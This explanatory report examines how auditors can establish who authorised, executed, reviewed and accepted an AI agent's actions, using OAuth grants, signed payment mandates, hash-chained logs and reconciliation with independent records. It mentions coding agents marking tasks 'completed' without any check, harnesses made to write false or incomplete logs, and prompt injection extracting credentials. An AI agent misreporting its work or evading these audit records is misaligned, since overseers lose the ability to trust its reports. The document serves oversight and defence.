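# Auditing AI agents without full access to raw data: evidence of who authorised, executed, reviewed and accepted their actions

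## What an audit of an agent's actions has to establish

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, making payments or changing records in a database. An audit examines these actions afterwards to establish what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether it followed the rules set by the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. Auditors have long tested payments and accounts in this way. With agents, though, much of the evidence comes from the software being audited, and that evidence often contains data the operator is not allowed to share. In a memorandum of 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General told prosecutors to ask whether a company's records permit a reliable account of the human decisions around its AI and of what the AI did (Robinson, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, 2026).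 The memorandum creates no new legal duty.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small constructed teaching case. A firm runs an agent that may read one matter folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's stated rule is that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an email with an attachment, labelled tx-23, to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation click in the chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez. The mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, records the delivery. But the authorisation server, which issues the agent's permissions, holds no permission that covers this email. If the attachment was confidential, the firm has a leak and cannot show that anyone approved the email in the way its rules require.

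The model at the centre of an agent only generates text, so it cannot send an email by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (send_email, say) and gives its arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. A program called the harness runs the model, carries out the tool call and returns the result to the model. The harness usually writes the log as well, so the entry about Alvarez's click comes from software that the firm controls.

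### Four roles

An audit has to establish who or what authorised, executed, reviewed and accepted an agent's action. Someone authorises an action by permitting it beforehand, and the agent or another system executes it. A person or a system may review the action or its result. An accountable party accepts the result by taking it as final and answering for it. In a one-person business, the owner and a single agent may fill all these roles. In the firm above, a lawyer might authorise the email, the agent and the gateway would execute it, a colleague or a second AI system might review what went out, and the partner in charge of the matter would accept it.

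Organisations often divide these roles deliberately. Zhao and colleagues cite a common payment control that requires one person to approve a payment and another to make it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST includes a control for this separation of duties. The paper also lists the fields that compliance guidance expects in an agent's audit record: the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the data accessed, the operation, the outcome of the policy check and a tamper-evident timestamp. These fields cover authorisation and execution, but none identifies who later reviewed or accepted the result.

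Execution can involve several parties. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on that the agent loads for a task) to tool to outside service. In one of its examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's skill to call an external service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but nothing about A. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also divides responsibility for the logs. Developers should build the logging, deployers should configure and protect it, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their audit trails coherent across organisations.

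Limited evidence suggests that authorisation is the weak point. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) analysed five security incidents and lists "missing attribution" among the failures, meaning that services could not tell an agent's actions from its human's and nothing tied an action to the person who authorised it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) ran an experiment with four coding agents and scored the trails they left on whether the work was authorised, done and checked. The author struck out 27 of 64 provisional points for authorisation because the agent's reference to its task or rules would not have held up if quoted in an audit finding.

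An agent's work may also go unreviewed. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 real sessions with a coding agent. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 had no check of any kind between the edit and the "completed" mark. The sessions came from one developer and one product, and the study did not capture tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent, so the figure suggests a problem but does not reliably measure how common it is. An agent's "completed" mark is a statement by the party that did the work, so an audit cannot treat it as evidence of review or acceptance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring every "verified" label to identify the validator, its evidence and how independent it was of the actor.

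### Five questions for the record

According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible audit verdict has five parts: the action, its context, a finding of compliance or violation, the party responsible, and the protection of the record that supports the verdict. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Question it answers | How a log can fail |
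|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but lacks the query and the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the email but omits an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide compliance? | The log has no field for an approval that the policy requires |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows agent B's call but omits the delegation from agent A |
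| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Anyone with access to the database can edit entries unnoticed |

A longer log does not help much if its entries lack the details needed to reconstruct the agent's actions. Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by action coverage rate and record fidelity. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that leave any trace in the record. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the record preserves, averaged over the actions that left a trace. A log that holds only the names of the tools called can score 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

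Their main formal result concerns policy checkability. For a policy π, such as "the email tool requires prior user approval", F(π) is the set of fields needed to decide whether the policy was followed, and R is the set of fields an auditor can recover from all the relevant log entries taken together. The auditor can decide π only if F(π) is contained in R. If even one field in F(π) is missing from all of those entries, the policy is undecidable, meaning that the record supports neither a finding of compliance nor one of violation. For example, a firm that logged a million emails in detail but recorded no approval field could not show that it had followed the approval policy for any of them.

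The paper calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. That definition is a little too strict. If a policy restricts both the recipient and the attachment, a record that shows a forbidden recipient proves a violation even if it holds nothing about the attachment. It is safest to read the result as being about proving compliance, where every field matters.

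The framework also handles only structural rules, which a machine can check against fields. A rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer" falls outside it. Nian and colleagues argue informally that the five dimensions are enough, draw their supporting evidence from their own tools, and have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework still seems sound as a list of what to require of a log, and the failures in the table are easy to recognise.

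### From a vague claim to an auditable one

The five dimensions concern single actions. Operators tend to make claims about all of them at once, as the firm does when it says that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict, and when the auditor can in fact obtain the records:

- the policy and its version
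- the scope, meaning the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, each with a named writer
- the decision rule

"Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log. So does the firm's statement about email, which contains no policy version, period, record or writer. The authors rewrite it like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person approves every external email." |
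| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the authorisation server, that lists the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before sending. |
| Scope | All the agent's emails to addresses outside the firm that carried an attachment, from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
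| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorisation server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below, applied to P-7 |

The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This claim is weaker than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. A client who relied on the first wording might object, but the rewording at least makes the difference clear before the audit starts.

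An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authentic action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions conformed to the policy. Otherwise, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

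Three emails from the case show how the rule applies. For tx-19, the authorisation server recorded Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later, to the same recipient and with a matching attachment. This email met the policy. For tx-23, the only evidence is the click in the chat window, which is a confirmation and not a grant. If the grant log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. For tx-31, the grant log for the hour was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether a grant existed. The finding is therefore undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

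One email delivered in March without a matching grant is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, an auditor must match every March delivery to a grant and have evidence from outside the agent's own log that no delivery is missing. Even then, the audit does not show what Alvarez understood when approving a grant or settle who is legally responsible. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real records, so it is not known how often real claims would be undecidable.

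### Why the operator cannot simply hand over the log

These things would be easier to establish if the auditor could read everything, but agent logs can contain sensitive information. Each time a tool returns output, the harness adds it to a running transcript for the model to use at the next step. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a routine debugging command that listed the programs running on a machine, including one whose command line contained an access key for a cloud AI service. The key stayed in the transcript, although nobody had typed it into the conversation. File names can also reveal sensitive information before anyone opens the file, as with a path that ends in legal/layoff_bob.pdf.

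Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 log records containing strings that looked like passwords or keys, in 16 of their 45 sessions. Of these records, 654 were the agent's own messages, 628 were arguments to tools and only 44 were prompts from the human. Many matches were repeats or fit only looser patterns, and the high-confidence ones came down to five distinct keys. Accidentally giving an outsider five live keys would still be a serious leak.

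Personal data spreads in the same way. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five older models on 100 scenarios each. The agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios but leaked almost none in their final answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that a leak can occur at any step of a run. An auditor who reads the full log therefore sees far more than the agent's users did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) warns that a step-by-step trace can also reveal a system's proprietary logic.

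Attorney-client privilege and court orders can also limit what an operator shares with an auditor. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) restates the traditional US rule that the privilege protects only communications among privileged parties. An operator that gives an outside auditor a log quoting its lawyers' advice may therefore put that protection at risk. In Airbnb v. Tillman, decided on 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge held that a defendant had submitted confidential files to an AI tool merely by giving it access to them, although he argued that the files had never left his own drive. Robinson's *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (2026) reports that the defendant had not first certified the safeguards the order required. An operator under a similar order would have to consider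 its requirements before giving an AI auditor access to its logs.

A complete, permanent audit log adds to the risk of exposing private data. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes an email agent whose actions need both a permission check and a lasting record. A naive design copies the recipient, subject line and body of each message into the checking service and then into a log that nobody can alter. The log becomes a second store of the company's correspondence, kept for years, and nothing can be deleted from it without breaking the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log a high-value target for this reason.

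Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on audit design rather than a sixth dimension. This is reasonable, because a log that exposed everybody's data could still answer all five questions. But protecting privacy can remove evidence that those questions depend on. If the recipient's address is deleted to protect the recipient, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the action followed a policy about recipients. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) finds the same tension, since stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer, and proposes to protect only the records that a finding depends on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests a different view for each reader, so that auditors see policy versions, permission scopes and overrides, while an affected person sees only the action that concerns them. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not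 established which privacy techniques would leave the evidence good enough for an audit.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most attempts to ease this tension rest on three cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data of any length by a public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In the email case, the gateway computed the hash of each attachment it delivered, so an auditor can tell, without reading either file, whether the one a person approved is the one that was sent.

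A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a secret key. The holder uses the key to compute a value from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If someone alters the data afterwards, the check fails. The signature is not evidence that the content is true, because a harness can sign a false log entry as easily as a correct one.

Nian and colleagues use both tools to grade evidence integrity on a four-level scale. The lowest level is a log with no protection. The second is a log that allows new entries but not deletions. The third links each entry by hash to the one before, and the highest has entries with signatures that an outsider can check.

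A *commitment* is a published value that fixes hidden data, so its owner can reveal the data later but cannot replace it. A hash can serve as a commitment, but short or guessable data needs a random value mixed in before hashing. Otherwise, anyone who suspects that a hidden field contains press@example.net can hash that address and compare the hashes.

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* applies the idea to an agent's tool calls. Software on the customer's side hashes the full arguments of a call, then removes anything sensitive. The permanent log contains only the hash and a few harmless details, such as the domain of the recipient's address. An auditor who later receives the original arguments can recompute the hash and confirm that they match the entry. However, the auditor cannot confirm that the software hashed the arguments it actually used, because no other party in this design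 saw them.

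## Evidence of who authorised an action

Two of the emails in the firm's case have records of apparent approval: a grant from the authorisation server for tx-19, and a click recorded in the agent's chat window for tx-23. An auditor can check only the grant, because a system outside the agent issued it after Alvarez signed in.

Most proposals for agents build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to use OAuth for agents. It is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops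 internet standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft and continued it under a new name, AI Identity Management System (AIMS). It is still work in progress and creates no legal duty.

### From sign-in to service check

Applied to the firm, the draft's procedure has four steps.

1. The agent proves its own identity, using a unique identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The language model must have no access to the credential, because instructions hidden in a document could trick the model into revealing it.
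2. The agent sends Alvarez's browser to the authorisation server. Alvarez signs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the access that the agent requests.
3. The server sends a code back to the agent. The agent authenticates itself and exchanges the code for an access token, a piece of data that carries the grant.
4. The agent presents the token to the service it wants to use. The service verifies the token itself or asks the server whether it is still valid, then applies its own rules and either acts or refuses.

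Alvarez's password never reaches the agent, and both the server and the service can keep records that the agent does not write. In the case, the firm's gateway logged deliveries but did not check for a grant, so tx-23 went out without one. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues list adding this check among the firm's next steps.

Many agents today instead log in as the user and click through websites, so the service can identify only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent. With impersonation, even a perfect log at the service could not show whether Alvarez or the agent sent an email.

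A valid token does not always mean that a person approved anything, because OAuth also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user. The firm's policy, P-7, excludes such tokens, but a service may still accept them, so an auditor has to look for them.

### The fields an auditor needs

| Field | What it lets an auditor decide | Where it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who delegated the authority | The token's subject field |
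| Agent | Which agent could use the grant | The token's client identifier |
| Purpose | What task the person had in mind | An optional summary of the goal, which South and colleagues propose adding |
| Limits | Which services, data and operations the grant covers | The token's audience and scope fields |
| Recipient or amount | Whether the grant covers this particular action | An extra field that the operator's policy has to require |
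| Expiry | Whether the grant was valid when the agent acted | The token's expiry time |

Users often first state an agent's purpose and limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent read and write the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a formal rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023", and the user reviews the rule before it takes effect. If the rule names only that folder, it will not cover a 2024 folder created later. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation and that rules go out of date. An auditor therefore needs the original instruction as well as the rule, since the agent may have followed a rule that did not express what the user wanted.

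The recipient and the amount are the fields most likely to be missing. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for the audit log:

- the agent's identifier
- the person or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier linking related entries
- the risk assessment behind the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, with its cause

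Zhao and colleagues point out that this list includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A firm could follow the list exactly and keep entries amounting to "send email: allowed", and nobody could tell from them whether an email met P-7.

Tokens can contain personal data and transaction details. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing advice that services should log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. An auditor with such a log can see that the service accepted a particular token, but needs the authorisation server's record to find out what the token permitted. This protects privacy but makes the audit depend on that one record, and for tx-31 the firm had lost an hour of it.

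### Why a click is weaker than a grant

The agent's log entry for tx-19 names a grant, g-5531, and the server that issued it. The entry proves little by itself, because the agent could name a grant that does not exist or that covers a different email. The auditor therefore looks up g-5531 in the server's log, finds the matching approval and compares it with the gateway's delivery record. The agent, the server and the gateway each write their own record, but all three belong to the firm. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor who distrusts the whole firm, and not just the team that runs the agent.

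The entry for tx-23 names no grant and shows only that the agent's software recorded a click. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and require the agent to tie them to a grant from the server.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log of clicks can never support a claim that a person approved every action. Suppose Alvarez read the request and clicked. The agent's log would be identical if nobody had approved anything and the agent's software had written the same entry. The server and gateway logs would also be identical, because they contain nothing about the click. A rule that uses only these records must therefore return the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong if nobody had approved.

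The proof holds only if the account's holder gave the approval that the server recorded under their signed-in account. A stolen password or an unlocked laptop could let someone else give it, so the strength of the sign-in matters as much as the grant.

If the firm thinks P-7 is too strict, it could rewrite the policy to accept clicks, because the IETF draft leaves such policies to each operator. That would remove the violation for tx-23, but the claim would then be undecidable, because only the agent's side recorded the click. The click is still a useful lead, since the auditor can ask Alvarez about it.

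A better remedy is for the authorisation server to record the approval itself, as a grant. When the agent needs approval, the server can send a push notification to Alvarez's phone and record the answer. An existing protocol supports this, but Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task, and that further design work may be necessary. Most clicks occur at that point, so the standard is unfinished for the most common case.

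### Tying approval to the exact action

A grant worded only as "may send email" would cover tx-19, but it would also cover an email that sends the firm's client list to a competitor. It shows that Alvarez trusted the agent with email but not whether Alvarez approved a particular message. To count as approval of an action, a grant has to fix the arguments that determine the action's effect. P-7 fixes the recipient and the attachment but not the body of the email, so an agent could write anything there and still comply.

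Loose grants are also easier to steal and reuse. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction or increase the amount of an existing one. They propose a transaction token, which a service obtains in exchange for the access token and uses for its internal steps. It contains a unique transaction identifier and details such as the amount, and it cannot be used for any other transaction or amount. However, the issuer adds these details after the agent has made its request, so the token can show what amount the service processed but is not, by itself, evidence that a person saw that amount.

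Having a person approve every action separately would give the most precise record, but people stop reading when the requests keep coming, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". Zhao and colleagues warn that approving actions one by one may also encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests. They prefer approving a limited batch, as P-7 allows. If the grant lists each document by its hash, an auditor can check every email in the batch as strictly as if Alvarez had approved each one separately.

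Some batches list no actions and only set limits, such as refunds up to a certain amount. The person approves a range, and the agent chooses within it. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a product demonstration in which an agent had permission to process refunds under $25. A refund of $18 went through, and a control outside the model stopped one of $40. The refusal is also useful evidence because it shows that the limit worked at least once.

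A limit on each refund does not cap the total, because an agent could issue a thousand refunds of $18. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes also checking each request against a total limit, and reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. Without the reservation, two requests arriving together could both pass the check and together exceed the limit. An auditor can therefore rely on a total limit only if the running total kept alongside it is accurate.

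Approving a batch that lists each action seems best for emails and documents, where the person can know the contents in advance. Approving limits suits purchases and refunds, where the details emerge later, but it gives weaker evidence that the person authorised any single action.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens to show on whose behalf an agent acts. An ID token identifies the person, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The person then signs a delegation token that references both, for example by their hashes, and states the limits and expiry of the agent's authority. Anyone who trusts the service that logged the person in can verify all three.

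In their example of a longer chain, a user asks a project-management agent, Alice, for financial data. Alice forwards the request to an accounting agent, Bob, with a description of what the user has allowed. Bob replies with a precise interpretation of that permission, which is read-only access to one dataset, limited to the total amount and vendor name. The user or Alice approves this interpretation, and Bob later returns a receipt listing its actions and the resources it used.

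Authority should stay the same or narrow at each step of delegation. If G₁ is the set of actions a person permits the first agent, and G₂ and G₃ are the sets passed to the second and third agents, then G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁ should hold. Suppose Alvarez lets one agent email three documents, and that agent lets a second agent email only one of them. If the second agent tells a third to send all three, each email still falls within Alvarez's original grant. The auditor can detect the violation only by comparing the third agent's permission with the second's, so the original grant is not enough to audit the chain.

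The chain can break at several points:

- Alice may approve Bob's reading of the limits, in which case the record shows one agent approving another and no person approving either.
- An agent may pass on its own token, so that the service sees the wrong agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding tokens in this way and recommend exchanging them for new ones.
- The work may cross into another organisation with its own authorisation server. The first agent can exchange its token for one that the other server accepts, but the auditor then needs records from both organisations.
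- The person may withdraw the original permission while tokens further down remain in use. The draft requires services to stop accepting a token once they receive notice of its withdrawal, but it does not require them to subscribe to such notices.

Kasselman and colleagues require an audit log, but they only recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain behind a task. Zhao and colleagues leave responsibility across chains of agents to future work. *Provable Authority* goes further on a related question, whether the person had the authority to delegate at all. It proposes checking an agent's permission against the same record of authority that governs an organisation's human staff, and repeating the check each time someone relies on that permission. Without this check, a junior employee could issue a technically valid grant for a payment that only a director may approve.

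### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have developed these ideas in the most detail. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its sign-in standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides approval of a purchase into two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and by what method.

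When the user is present, the merchant first signs the proposed order, including its price. A "trusted surface", an approval screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, then shows the order to the user and obtains consent, for example through a fingerprint. After that, the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, so later changes to the items or price can be detected. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

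When the user is absent, the agent works from "open" mandates that the user approved earlier, which set limits such as permitted shops or a maximum price. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user lets an agent buy a particular pair of trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the checkout mandate expires after an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandates fall within the user's limits.

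| Party | What it receives | What AP2 keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted surface | The contents of both mandates | Nothing that the user has to approve |
| Shopping agent | Both mandates and both receipts | Sensitive card data |
| Merchant | The checkout mandate and a payment token | Other shops and items that the user would have allowed |
| Credential provider (such as a digital wallet) and card network | The payment mandate, with payee, amount, payment method and order hash | The items in the order |
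| Merchant's payment processor | The payment mandate and the order hash | The items in the order |

This division suits an audit with limited access because an auditor can confirm from the payment mandate that a payment stayed within its limit without learning what the user bought. If the goods matter, the auditor obtains the checkout mandate, recomputes the order's hash and uses it to match the two mandates. The merchant may hold one mandate and the payment companies the other, so copies can also exist outside the operator. But the specification doesn't set how long anyone must keep them, and one company may play several or all of the roles, in which case it sees everything and there are no independent copies.

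The value of a mandate also depends on who vouches for the approval screen. Under AP2, either a credential issuer outside the agent, such as a bank, or the company that provides the agent may guarantee that the screen obtained the user's consent. In the second case, the company signs the mandates with its own key. If that company is the one under audit, the mandates have much of the same weakness as tx-23, because the evidence of the user's consent comes from the audited party. AP2 forbids the agent from accessing the key directly, but an auditor would still have to test whether the agent can.

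Another weakness is that a manipulated agent might use a single open mandate for two purchases. Under AP2, the agent's own software is supposed to prevent this, and payment companies may reject the second purchase but don't have to. According to *Provable Authority*, Lan and colleagues have designed an addition to AP2 that enforces single use.

The card networks also have their own schemes. *Provable Authority* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants, which is a narrower task than proving that a user approved a purchase. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents Verifiable Intent as the evidence layer for AP2, so that card issuers, networks and merchants can check a user's authorisation without relying on anyone's private logs. AP2's documentation consists of specifications and code samples, so it does not show how well AP2's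 mandates work as evidence in real disputes.

### What a valid grant leaves open

AP2's mandates are a durable record of a signature, though Kaushik calls them a "durable record of consent". AP2's specification also treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user saw, which they are only if the trusted surface displayed the same terms that it signed. Even then, a user may have approved the terms without reading or understanding them. Similarly, in tx-19, the server's log records that Alvarez approved a recipient and a 64-character SHA-256 hash, but not whether Alvarez had opened the attachment.

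A grant also does not determine who is legally liable. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a principal can be responsible for an act it did not permit if a third party reasonably believed the act was authorised. South and colleagues note that courts have yet to settle how this doctrine applies to AI agents. If it does apply, a firm could be bound by an order that its agent placed without any grant. Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

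A grant may still affect who bears a loss. South and colleagues note that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, a party may escape the consequences of an error if the other party failed to follow an agreed security procedure that would have caught it. They argue that verifiable delegation could serve as such a procedure, so a merchant that skipped the check might have to absorb the cost of a mistaken order. AP2 aims only to supply evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own liability rules. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they hand to agents. Under such a rule, if the grant were missing, the firm would still be responsible for tx-23 but would lack the record it needs to explain what happened.

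## Evidence of what the agent did

A grant shows only what an agent had permission to do, so an auditor also needs a record of what it did. The record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it. For tx-19, the auditor can use the mail gateway's delivery record. If the gateway kept no log, the only evidence of the email would be an entry written by the software under audit.

### Places to record an action

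An email passes several points on its way from the model to the recipient, and someone can keep a record at each of them.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The team that runs the agent | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and tool outputs | Anything it fails to write down or writes down wrongly |
| Operator's gateway | Another team at the operator | Each action that passes through it, with its arguments | Actions that take another route |
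| The agent's computer | Whoever administers it | Programs started and files changed | What the action was for |
| Model provider | An outside company, unless the operator runs its own model | Each request to the model and each reply | What the tools then did |
| Receiving service | Often another organisation | The request that arrived and the response | Everything the agent did elsewhere |

The harness has the most information about the agent's actions, but it belongs to the party under audit and holds most of the sensitive data. A receiving service has far less information and is often independent of the operator. Having less is partly an advantage when an audit has limited access. The service already has the data the agent sent it, so an auditor can get evidence of one action from it without opening the agent's whole transcript.

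A gateway's log is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Rhodes and Kang (2026) state this condition in *Proof of Execution*, which describes a design where only one component has the credentials to make changes. They show that this exclusive control makes the record complete, but they count a leaked credential as a deployment failure that their cryptography cannot rule out. In the firm's case, the gateway's log would prove little about what the agent did in March if the agent also had the password to a webmail account.

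Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer may have no gateway. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small trusted program on the owner's machine that every agent action must pass through and that logs each one. The design protects the log from the agent but not from anyone with administrator access, who could stop the program and rebuild the log. The administrator is usually the owner, so the log is good evidence to the owner but weaker evidence to an outsider who doubts the owner.

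### What the harness's own log is worth

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far an auditor can rely on a log that only the harness writes. They first examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no such record, and the other three had only an append-only log written by that same software. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing files and lines. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the other framework partial credit. Human annotators checked a sample of the study's other judgements but none of these sixteen, so the count depends on the two models.

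The researchers then gave one harness a hash chain, which links each log entry to the one before, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. Half of the records omitted a reply from the model, and half contained a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 because the harness computed it over whatever it wrote.

Logs can also lose entries when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked orderly and complete.

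Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could still notice that something was wrong. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, using models from three vendors, for 364 runs in total. They then altered 115 of the resulting records in one place each and gave readers the altered and original versions separately. The readers were three language models and a panel of people, with three people judging each record by majority vote.

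| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had discarded alterations that were easy to spot, so clumsier ones would presumably be caught more often.

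The same models identified what had gone wrong in a task in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the log, but in at most 17 per cent when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. According to Gemini's output, about 96 per cent of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but the true share was 41 per cent. A harness log is therefore useful for diagnosing a failure, but a confident reading of the log is not necessarily reliable.

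### Why a sealed log can still be incomplete

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove that no seal on the operator's own log can show that the log is complete. The 28 false records could suggest that a better seal would help, but it still couldn't show completeness. Their argument resembles the one about confirmation clicks and has four steps.

1. Suppose every email the agent sent in March had a valid grant. The agent's log lists all of them, and its signatures and hash chain verify.
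2. Now suppose the agent also sent one more email, without a grant, and the harness wrote nothing about it.
3. The log contains exactly the same entries in both cases, so its hashes and signatures are the same too.
4. An auditor who has only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and only "undecidable" is correct in both.

A stronger signature would not reveal the missing email, because the harness never created a log entry to sign. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the log's latest hash lodged with an outside party, would not reveal it either. It can show that nobody has rewritten the log since the copy was lodged, which is evidence of integrity, but not that the harness had recorded everything up to then, which is completeness.

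The proof assumes that the operator's team can leave out an action but never invents one. Dai and colleagues made a harness do both, but invented entries only make the seal weaker evidence, because the same log then fits even more possible histories. The proof does depend on the extra email leaving no trace in any independent record the auditor reads. If every external email has to pass through a gateway that the agent's team cannot alter, the gateway's log differs between the two cases, and the auditor can tell them apart.

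### Comparing two records in both directions

An auditor with a second record can check it against the agent's log in both directions, which is called reconciliation. A delivery in the gateway's log with no entry in the agent's log is an omission. An email in the agent's log with no delivery in the gateway's log may be an invention or a failed attempt. Where both logs have an entry, the auditor compares the recipient and the attachment's hash.

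Zhao and colleagues extend the firm's case with an example that shows why both logs are necessary. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no grant that matches the fourth email, but the auditor cannot report a violation by the agent because nobody has established that the agent sent it. The remedy is to have the gateway record which program submitted each message.

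Dai and colleagues automated this comparison. They placed a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness at the two points the harness cannot avoid. One part copies every request to the model and every reply, and the other lists the programs started and the files changed. Fixed rules then compare the ledger with the harness's log in both directions.

The fairest test used 84 new runs with another vendor's model, and the researchers fixed all their rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for entries that the harness had invented or changed flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for missing entries flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls.

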